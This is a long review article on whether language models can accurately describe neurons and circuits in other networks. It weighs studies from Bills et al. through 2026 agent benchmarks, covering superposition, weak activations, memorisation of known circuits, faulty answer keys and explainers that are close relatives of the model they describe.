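| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| Method | GPT-4 describes neurons from excerpts | Preliminary audits with newer tools | Agents run experiments and write descriptions |
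| What has to be true | Simulation score above 0.7 | The pole has one main job | The judge predicts whether the neuron fires |
| Result | About 1.7% of neurons | About 90% of poles | 95% accuracy against random text |

A neuron can have one main job and still fail the 2023 standard. For example, a neuron might fire only on the first US state named in a text, while GPT-4 describes it as "names of US states". In a ten-token sentence that names three states, the real activation might be 8 on the first state and 0 on every other token. If the judge predicts 10 on all three states and 0 elsewhere, the simulation score is 0.51. Bills and colleagues would not have counted this neuron among their 1.7%, although an auditor who worked out its rule would say that it has one main job.

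Auditors also have to decide what counts as one job. One of Cammarata's examples, a neuron for the *Titanic*, also responds more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor who looks only at strong activations will probably see one job, while one who includes the weak ones may see several related jobs. An automated tool also listed unrelated jobs for this neuron, but the researchers looked more closely and found that it was often predicting the word "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the text before each activation.

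Cammarata says all this himself and warns readers not to rely too heavily on the number. He says he kept it because early reviewers felt lost without one. When he looks only at strong activations in smaller samples, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

The choice of subject model, rather than a better explainer, probably accounts for part of the gain. Cammarata's work on image models gives the clearest evidence. InceptionV1, an image classifier that researchers studied heavily in the field's early years, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with architectural improvements that later designers had adopted for other reasons, keeping its size and training data the same. He found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable.

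Model size cannot explain why neuron descriptions score so much higher for the Qwen models than for GPT-2. The Qwen models have more than 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, and in 2023 scores fell as the subject model grew. If that trend had continued with the same methods, the Qwen neurons should have been harder to describe. Other differences must have outweighed the effect of size, possibly including the subject's architecture, the agents' experiments, the explainer's strength and the easier tests.

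To separate these causes, researchers could run the 2026 agents on GPT-2 XL and use the 2023 simulation score. If the descriptions were still poor, much of the improvement would be due to the newer subject models. Researchers could then give GPT-4 the same tools. If it did nearly as well as a current model, the tools would matter more than the explainer's strength. Small explainers trained only to describe neurons would make a useful third comparison. The figures from 2023 and 2026 show that descriptions of neurons have become more useful, but without experiments like these, they don't show that a stronger model writes more accurate ones.

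### Can a short description be true?

Even a perfect explainer cannot write a short, true description of a neuron if none exists. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, mainly because they disagree about superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons. An earlier article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, argues that superposition can arise naturally in training when each concept is rare. Two rare concepts seldom occur together, so the whole pattern of activations usually indicates which one is present.

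If superposition is common, many neurons respond to arbitrary mixtures of features. A neuron might fire on "Ohio", on "helium" and on Korean surnames. The explanation "US states" would then be wrong for most of its activations, and an accurate explanation would have to list the unrelated things it fires on. A better explainer could write that list but could not replace it with a shorter description.

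Evidence from 2023 supports this picture. In a small language model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the person rating it could not form any hypothesis about it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect a property of the text from one or a few neurons. Their results were more mixed. In the early layers, many properties seemed to be in superposition across small groups of neurons, but the middle layers had neurons that appeared to be dedicated to one property, such as the language of the passage. The accuracy of a short label might therefore depend on where in the network the neuron is.

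Cammarata now thinks that most apparent mixtures are not arbitrary, because a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then adds related ones. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The first and last would seem unrelated to anyone who hadn't seen the middle step. He makes a similar argument about a famous neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, he now believes that it responds to a V shape shared by both.

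If he is right, a stronger explainer could contribute more by finding the common pattern where a weaker one would write "cats and cars". But a fluent model can find something in common between almost any two things, and "objects that people keep at home" also covers cats and cars. To test whether the V shape is the real reason the neuron fires, a researcher would have to show the network V shapes that aren't part of a cat or a car. The label predicts that the neuron will fire on them. If the neuron doesn't fire, the explainer has invented a connection.

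Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what counts as a single concept, so they classify neurons mainly by their connections to other neurons. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a system for describing such neurons. One agent proposes broad explanations from passages that strongly activate the neuron, and others break these into simple parts and group the parts by meaning. Another agent then revises the descriptions using the neuron's activations. The result can be a short list of meanings, which describes the neuron better than one vague phrase covering them all.

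Shone and Dunlap sampled cases from language models and checked what a neuron was adding to the residual stream in each. In about 1% of cases or fewer, it added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron, for example, promotes "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel author. The texts that activate it would be hard to describe briefly, but the short label "promotes the name John" is true of its output in both cases. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so one description of the output can apply to all of those layers.

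This evidence comes from a different group using a different method, and it supports the same conclusion as Goodfire's. Most neurons in the models studied so far probably have a true description of their strong activations that fits in a sentence or a short list. The evidence is much weaker for everything else neurons do.

### Weak activations and unusual text

Descriptions miss weak activations, but this might not matter if the model hardly uses them. Tigges and colleagues also tested this. In each layer, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had chosen for a token, and set the others to zero. This removed about 92% of the activations and raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9%.

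That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured the share of its neurons each model needs on each token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In every family of dense models (those that do not divide their MLPs into experts), the larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

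The trend favours Goodfire's view, but even 21.5% is well above the 7.8% that Goodfire kept. Part of the difference comes from how the neurons were counted. Goodfire's model also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's neurons too, the same procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together, including the shared expert's, reduced the share needed to 12%.

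These shares affect how much of a network the descriptions can cover. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons on each token, so its average neuron is needed on 21.5% of tokens. Only 6% of a neuron's activations lie above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so many of the activations that matter must be moderate. Descriptions are likely to predict moderate activations less precisely.

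The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons only receive the tokens that the router sends them. If the router sent one expert nothing but geographical names, a neuron in it could look like a clean "US states" neuron even if it would also have fired on chemical elements. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of the selectivity came from the sorting. It is unclear whether this applies to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model.

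An average over ordinary text can also hide large failures on rare text. If the loss on 1% of typical tokens almost quadrupled and stayed the same on the rest, the average would rise by about 2.9%. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a similar concern about all of Goodfire's results. People want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so a description has to hold on text unlike the text that produced it. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), system prompts, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also sensibly proposes that an explanation should at least help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

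A label that correctly describes a neuron's behavior on encyclopedia articles and news may be wrong about its behavior on a jailbreak. This matters more for safety than for most other uses, because an auditor would care most about the jailbreak.

### The critics and Goodfire's answers

Cammarata's essay attracted a lot of attention, and several well-known researchers thought it went too far. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. The criticism that it was a hunch is now somewhat weaker, because Cammarata had called the essay a working hypothesis, and less than four weeks later Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published measurements. But those measurements came from a different model and did not directly test the 90% estimate. inneratom-ai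 plans a labelling study to test that estimate directly.

More independent tests would help because Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

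Jacob Hilton puts researchers' understanding of top models at less than 0.01% and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Results from inneratom-ai help show how he could be right even if nearly every neuron has a true label. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token to stay within the permitted loss, compared with about 14,000 for the smallest. A complete explanation of how the largest model chose one word would have to cover all those neurons, their connections and the attention heads. The number of neurons per token also rose with size in the other dense families, but by much less, ranging from 1.4-fold in Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3. A complete account of a single prediction therefore needs more labels as models grow.

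Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. The International Business Times article on Cammarata summarised Nanda as objecting that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Nanda already knew that some individual neurons were readable, having helped to find some in 2023 for *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. His team had also become less ambitious about reverse-engineering whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues announced that they would focus on problems directly relevant to making AI safe.

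By that practical standard, descriptions of neurons already have some value. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using automated descriptions, the passages that most activated each neuron, and the words each neuron promoted. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because the descriptions were used alongside other evidence, the result does not show how well they would have worked alone.

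Cammarata has accepted part of the criticism. He said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that the good news was not a full solution. He also called the importance of combinations of neurons an open question.

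## Can strong models work out what the parts of a circuit do?

Describing a component of a circuit is harder than labelling a neuron, because what the component does depends on the other components. Strong models often describe its role roughly correctly, but they are less reliable at designing and running the experiments that would prove the description right.

The best-known circuit is the part of GPT-2's smallest version that completes text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Tal Haklay and colleagues summarise the published account of how it works in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use that signal to steer later heads away from "John". The later heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the end of the sentence. Human researchers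 needed many experiments to establish this.

MAIA, the agent for image models, had already shown that a model can design its own experiments and revise its hypotheses. Haklay and colleagues, including three of MAIA's creators, built a similar agent for circuits in language models, using Claude Opus 4.1 as the explainer.

### One head, step by step

The agent receives a list of the circuit's components and 20 example sentences, and studies one component at a time. In one run, it examined head 9 in layer 9, which is a name mover according to the published analysis.

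It first looked at two kinds of evidence for ten of the sentences. Attention patterns show how much weight the head gives to each earlier token, and the logit lens converts the head's output into the next words it favours. When Kenneth was giving something, the head put 0.87 of its attention on Ryan, the other person. Its output also strongly favoured the name it attended to, often with a probability above 0.9.

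The agent then wrote down five hypotheses. For example, the head might find the recipient of a gift, or it might find whoever isn't acting, regardless of the verb. Or it might follow a simple rule about position, such as looking at names near the start of the sentence.

To tell these hypotheses apart, the agent wrote new sentences. In one, Sarah "talked to" someone instead of giving them something. Others reversed the order of the names or added a third person. The agent also replaced the head's activation with its activation on a sentence about different people.

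According to its final description, the head finds the person who isn't acting when the sentence reaches "to" after an action verb. The head attended to that person with a weight of 0.7 to 0.95, but it did not do the same for companies or celestial bodies. Ablating the head lowered the correct name's probability by 0.08 to 0.16.

This is close to the published role, and the restriction to people's names is a useful addition. But the agent attributes the whole rule to one head, while in the published analysis earlier heads rule out "John". An agent that studies each head separately can easily make this mistake, because the effects of earlier heads show up in the head it is examining.

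The agent also concluded that the head carries information about structure and not about who the person is, because patching it did not transfer a specific name. In the published account, the head copies the name itself. The circuit has two other name movers, which may have kept supplying the original name while the agent patched this one. The agent added that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", but none of its experiments had tested this.

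### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues ran the agent on six circuits that other researchers had already explained.

| Task | Example | Subject model | Components | Published roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | John gave a drink to → Mary | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Naming the recipient | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | A war lasted from 1732 to 17 → a number above 32 | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
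| Acronyms | Chief Executive Officer, CE → O | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | The colour of one of several listed objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | The object in one of several boxes | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent made 6,382 tool calls over three runs of each task, averaging 4.5 rounds of experiments and 14.2 calls per component. Another model, GPT-5, judged each description by matching it to one of the published roles for that circuit.

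For comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 also described every component in a single pass over a fixed set of results. The agent and the single pass both agreed with the published roles fairly often but not consistently, and the agent did no better overall.

The grading may have hidden some of the agent's advantage. The judge only had to choose the nearest of two to seven published roles, so a description could be vague or partly wrong and still match. In the greater-than circuit, for example, all four MLPs have one role and all eight heads have the other, so an explainer could get the right answer just by knowing whether a component is an MLP or a head. The judge also gave no credit for how the agent reached its conclusion. The agent's discovery that a head ignores companies would give it no advantage if the single pass had already matched the right role.

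Experiments did seem to help the agent that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built to explain features. One feature was first labeled as being about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but after testing, the agent found that it mainly responds to informal French. Across three explainers, a revised explanation ranked best for 64% to 83% of features.

Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because the agent produced up to four revisions of each explanation and the first version counted as best only if it ranked above all of them. With four revisions, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time. The French example is better evidence than the win rates that experiments can correct a label.

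### Recall, guesswork and a faulty answer key

Claude may also have known some of the answers in advance. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit for naming the recipient, without giving it any experimental results, it recited the published findings. It listed all 16 heads in five of the six roles, with layer and head numbers, and wrongly added two heads to one role. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit but got more details wrong.

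Nothing in the agent's work made it obvious that Claude already knew the circuit. Claude did not mention recognising the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the published terms. One of the few signs was in the single pass, where Claude called head 9.9 a "name mover". Both versions made mistakes about a circuit that Claude could largely recite, so an imperfect score doesn't rule out memorisation.

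The explainer can also guess how a circuit works from the task it performs. Claude wrote that it did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but from one example it described a procedure much like the published one: link each object to its box, store the link, find the box in the question and copy the object. Anyone thinking about how to solve the task might propose the same steps. Researchers have fully explained only a few circuits, and most of these perform tasks with an obvious solution.

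To find out whether Claude used the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it. They mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

Claude sees the real results at α = 0 and only shuffled ones at α = 1. Accuracy fell substantially for both the agent and the single pass, but only when α was above 0.7. If Claude were simply reciting the circuit from memory, its accuracy would hardly have changed.

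That threshold has more than one explanation. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on "Mary". At 70% noise, "Mary" keeps at least 0.27, and the shuffling moves 0.63 to some other token. The true peak is then much weaker than the false one in that sentence. But over ten sentences, the false peak lands in different places while the true one stays on the recipient, so a careful reader could still find the pattern. Claude may have done this, or used its memory to fill in what the noise obscured. The drop at higher noise levels shows that memory alone did not produce its answers.

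The published answers can be wrong too. One analysis of Pythia-160M describes head 6 in layer 2 as a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent did not find this pattern consistently. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 passages of ordinary text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published answer.

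The entity-tracking circuit has a similar problem on a larger scale. According to its published analysis, 40 heads fetch the object from the box named in the question. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples, and only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time. One did so in 2% of cases. For another head, the logit lens's top prediction was an object from the wrong box in 66% of cases. Some of these heads may still help a little, but "fetches the correct object" is not a good description of all of them.

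### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the network's output.

An attention head has two parts that can be exchanged separately. Its query and key weights (KQ) determine which tokens it attends to. Its value and output weights (OV) determine what information it copies from them. The researchers swap each part between two heads and measure how much the network's next-word predictions change:

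distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0 if a swap leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers averaged the results over 40 examples of each task.

They then used the silhouette score to check whether heads that an explainer had grouped together were close to each other. Each head scores (b − a) / max(a, b), where *a* is its average distance to the rest of its group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. A head with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3 scores 0.33. If the explainer had put it in the other group, it would score −0.33. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all the heads.

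| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average (best run) | Single pass, average (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Recipient, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

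The models' groupings were better than random on all five tasks but usually worse, on average, than the experts'. The agent and the single pass again did about equally well. Results varied a lot from run to run, and the best groupings of the acronym circuit scored almost twice as high as the published one. A researcher could use the test to choose among runs without knowing the right answer.

It is less clear how far to trust the test. On GPT-2's recipient circuit, groupings that scored well tended to agree with the published groups, with a rank correlation of 0.74. On Pythia's version of the same task, the correlation was only 0.03. The distances might also mislead. Two heads that hardly affect the output will look interchangeable even if they do different things. Heads in distant layers may do the same job and still fail the swap, because each has learned to read the residual stream at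 its own layer.

The test also doesn't score the descriptions. An explainer could put all the name movers in one group, call them "heads that detect verbs" and still get a perfect score.

### Circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues avoided the memorisation problem by using the obscure InterpBench circuits that they had annotated. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 circuits with 163 components in total. Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and writes code to test it by intervening on the network. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, making at most three attempts in total.

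In one good run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 studied the network that calculates the running fraction of "x" tokens. It observed that an MLP's outputs were nearly identical for every letter except "x", for which the output was very different, and guessed that the MLP detects "x". It then replaced the MLP's output for "x" with its output for "c", which had about 97% of the effect of changing the letter itself. The reverse replacement had about 99% of the effect. The program confirms that this MLP detects "x".

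Khan and colleagues tested four explainers: GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a smaller open model.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role category | 79% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Correct overall task | 75% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
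| Code that ran without errors | 93% | 80% | 52% | 62% |
| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2, for 17 components) | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 0.71 |

The role categories are the easiest part. There are only five, and 72 of the 163 components are mappers, which transform the value at each token separately, so always guessing "mapper" would score 44%. In this benchmark, mappers, combiners and indicators are always MLPs, while aggregators and routers are always attention heads. The explainer has each component's type, so it could guess "mapper" for every MLP and "aggregator" for every head, and be right for 104 components, or 64%, without running any experiments. Qwen-3-Coder's 67% is barely better, and even Claude's 79% is a modest improvement.

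The score for the overall task has a different weakness, because the explainer can often infer the task just from the examples it sees of the network's inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same Claude model but without HyVE's prescribed steps. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, although it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases and never loaded the network in four.

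The quality of the descriptions is the best guide to whether the explainers understood the components, and the top score was only 0.59. A correct description gets full marks and a partly correct one gets half. One agent got the result of a head in the running-fraction network right but the mechanism wrong. It said the head attends mainly to the "x" tokens, when the head actually gives equal weight to every token so far. The agent had planned to ablate the head, but that test could not have exposed the mistake, because ablation would disrupt the answer under either description.

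Two of the four explainers, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also served as judges, which might have led them to favour their own work. To guard against this, Khan and colleagues counted only the lower of the two judges' scores. They also had two people rate the outputs for ten circuits without knowing which model had written them. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the two people agreed with each other at 0.83 on descriptions and 0.96 on overall tasks. The model judges agreed with the people at 0.76 and 0.80, respectively.

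This is good agreement, but the task was easy because the judges were given the correct answer and only had to recognise whether an explanation meant the same thing. Most components of real models have no such answer to compare with. Even the two people agreed at only 0.37 on whether a planned experiment would really test a hypothesis.

### Where the loop fails

For the 17 components that Khan and colleagues checked by hand, the three stronger explainer models almost always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations. Qwen-3-Coder often started from a sensible observation but added details it had no evidence for.

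The stronger models had trouble testing their hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code nearly always worked, but its tests often failed to rule out other explanations. Many of the errors were simple, such as arrays of the wrong shape or positions that were off by one because the agent forgot the marker at the start of the text. If an agent ran out of attempts, HyVE kept its last hypothesis as a tentative explanation, and a reader of the final report might not notice that this explanation had never passed a test.

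Removing the testing stage lowered every explainer's score for the overall task. Claude's fell from 75% to 65%, while GPT-5.4's fell only from 63% to 60%, perhaps because so many of its tests had failed to run. These results are compatible with those of Haklay and colleagues, whose agent did no better than a single pass, because their single pass also received patching results, while HyVE without its testing stage had none. Together, the two studies suggest that explainers benefit from evidence about cause and effect, but they do not show that an explainer benefits from choosing the experiments itself.

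### Arithmetic in a larger model

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, as it added three numbers, A + B + C. An earlier study, published after the explainers' training data cut-off dates, had located the circuit for this task. Khan's team used their own interventions to work out what each of ten components does. They deliberately included some that look important but aren't needed.

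One head carries A to the end of the sum. It puts 98% of its attention on A, and ablating it cuts the model's accuracy from 100% to 19%. C has backup routes, so ablating its main head still leaves 75% accuracy. Ablating the first backup alone makes almost no difference, but if both heads are ablated, a third becomes important.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out what the third head does. It first guessed that the head was a main carrier of C, but ablating it did not lower accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and ablated it together with the other two. Accuracy fell further than when only those two were ablated, as expected of a backup. A model making a single pass over fixed results would have found this only if someone had thought to include that combination.

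Three people rated the descriptions. Claude got eight of the ten right and two partly right. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions for the small networks, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong.

Gemini often mistook a correlation with the answer for a cause of it. For example, the output of the last layer's MLP points strongly towards the correct sum, and the logit lens puts the answer among its top five predictions 57% of the time, but ablating that MLP lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. Ten components of one circuit are too few to rank the explainers, but they do show that a high score on small artificial networks may not carry over to a real one.

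### Explaining a fault well enough to fix it

A correct account of a mechanism should also help someone change what a model does. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model than any of the explainers above, had made such a change. They asked it to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics by editing its weights instead of training it.

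According to *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026), Astra found that the small model often got stuck repeating itself, and traced the problem to one direction that the MLPs of two layers write into the residual stream. It based its edit on this diagnosis, subtracting the direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, and the model's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

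The edit did not make the model better at mathematical reasoning. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model already scores 44–52% with its long "thinking" mode switched off. Astra's edits also barely helped Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck repeating itself. These results support the explanation that the direction causes repetition, because removing such a direction should help a model that repeats itself and do little for one that doesn't.

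The result is weaker evidence than a single successful prediction would be, because Astra could try an edit, see how well it worked and try again. Franzen reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (2026) that the best attempt was allowed 50 rounds of evaluation, each of which could include hundreds of examples, and took 20.3 hours. Maier reports that another attempt, with half as many rounds, reached only 14.1%. There was one attempt at each limit, so nobody knows how often Astra would find the fault again.

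It is also unclear how much the job depended on Astra's strength. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a good human researcher could have done all of this. Some of the simpler experiments don't need a frontier model. In one, Astra used a small network's weights to work out which computer game the network had learned to play. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got a much smaller model to interpret weights in one of the same experiments.

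In its most relevant result for circuits, Astra examined the weights of three small language models and named the attention heads that copy earlier text. Maier reports that its lists exactly matched the heads the researchers had identified by measurement. Astra used a reliable test that human researchers had already published for finding such heads, whereas HyVE's explainers had to invent a new test for almost every component.

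## Does a stronger model read a network better than a close relative does?

General capability gives an explainer some advantage. Bills and colleagues found in 2023 that explanation scores rise with the explainer's capability, and EleutherAI found that open models labelled features somewhat worse than closed models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But none of the four explainers that Khan and colleagues tested on circuits did best at everything. Training in writing explanations can also help, as can being closely related to the subject model. For some kinds of explanation, a close relative, such as a copy of the subject model or an earlier version of it, does better than a much larger model.

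### Training a small model to describe neurons

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a research lab, described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about five cents each. Their method relied on making many attempts and learning from the best ones.

The researchers began with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap general model from OpenAI, and had it write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. A scoring model predicted the neuron's activations from each description, and the researchers kept the candidate with the highest simulation score. Scores for the same neuron could vary widely. For one neuron, a description listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, while four others, including one that mentioned "technical information or official documentation", scored between 0.01 and 0.28.

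The researchers then trained GPT-4o-mini on the winning descriptions. With 50 attempts per neuron, the trained version did as well as the untrained one did with 150. Finally, they used its best descriptions of 8,000 neurons to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o-mini.

This shows that training can make a small model a better explainer than a general model that only receives instructions. The researchers didn't test whether training can make up for a large difference in strength, because GPT-4o-mini was a budget model even in 2024 and they used no frontier model as an explainer.

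The comparison with a human expert is also less impressive than it looks. On 100 neurons, the trained GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.61 and the expert 0.55, but the model had 25 attempts at each neuron and the expert about three. The scoring model had learned from descriptions much like the ones it was scoring. When an ordinary language model did the scoring, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.38 and the expert 0.34.

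The small explainer may also have benefited from its origin, because both it and the scoring model started as copies of the subject model. The explainer saw only text with the strongly activating tokens highlighted, so it could not read the subject's activations directly. Still, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of training from any benefit of this shared origin.

### Reading a feature as if it were a word

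In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a close relative explains a model better by giving all their explainers the same kind of training. A feature's direction is a list of numbers, and a language model also turns each token it receives into a list of numbers. Instead of showing the explainer example texts, the researchers put the feature's list in the place of one token and asked what it meant, as if it were an unfamiliar word.

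The researchers studied explanations of Llama-3.1-8B. As ground truth, they used Neuronpedia's labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder. A language model had written each label from texts that activated the feature. The researchers trained the explainers on some features and tested them on 1,550 others.

One explainer was a copy of the subject. Another was Llama-3-8B, the subject's predecessor, which has the same architecture and had very similar training. The most capable was Llama-3.1-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters as the subject. Its activations are longer lists of numbers than the subject's, so the researchers added a step to convert the subject's activations into the larger model's. They tried starting that step from random values, and also preparing it in advance by matching the two models' activations on ordinary text.

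The scores in the table are out of 100. GPT-4.1-mini judged how well each description agreed with Neuronpedia's label. The last column shows a harder test, because the explainers had to describe whole residual-stream activations after training only on single features.

| Explainer | Agreement with labels | Simulation score, features | Simulation score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the subject) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
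| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prepared translation | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random translation | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |

The 70B model nearly caught up on single features once it had a good translation, but it remained far behind on whole activations. There it scored below the 38.9 of a simple method that found the most similar feature in the training data and repeated its label. An untrained copy of the subject, asked to define the activation as if it were a word, scored 43.3, though this counts only the best of five attempts.

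Llama-3-8B described the subject as well as the subject's own copy did, so being the same model gave no extra benefit. This suggests a more modest interpretation than Li and colleagues' conclusion that models have "privileged access" to their own internals. The benefit seems to come from the two models representing concepts with similar lists of numbers. When the researchers checked where the subject's features activated in each model, the patterns had a correlation of 0.94 for Llama-3-8B, 0.54 for the 70B model with its prepared translation, and close to zero for Qwen3-8B.

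If so, a better translation might further shrink a stronger model's disadvantage. Preparing the translation already raised the 70B model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. The 70B model's training also adjusted only a small set of added parameters, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, since the subject's copy did just as well when trained this way.

Capability still matters among related models. When the subject was Gemma 2 9B, a copy of it scored 43.5 for agreement with the labels, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1. Llama-3.1-8B, an unrelated model of similar size, scored 34.5.

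The labels were often wrong. A person examined 100 descriptions that the judge had given zero and found that the label was at fault in about 43 cases, while only about 27 were plainly the explainer's mistakes. For example, Neuronpedia labels one feature as concerning computational processes, but it responds to phrases such as "rather than", and the trained explainer correctly described it as comparisons and contrasts. The copy's descriptions also had a slightly higher simulation score than the labels it had learned from, 45.1 to 43.3.

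Close relatives also need fewer training examples. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy of the subject model reached 71% of its final agreement with the labels. Qwen3-8B reached only 35% of its final agreement, which was itself lower than the copy's.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

Faulty labels matter less if the explainer has to predict the result of an intervention, because researchers can measure it. In another test, Li and colleagues patched activations from a sentence such as "Rome is the capital of" into one such as "Paris is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the subject model's answer would change, and to what.

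After training, Qwen3-8B's answers about itself were exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B's answers about Qwen. Llama's answers about itself were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% for Qwen's answers about Llama. Without training, only 5% of Qwen's answers about itself were right, so a model cannot simply report these things when asked.

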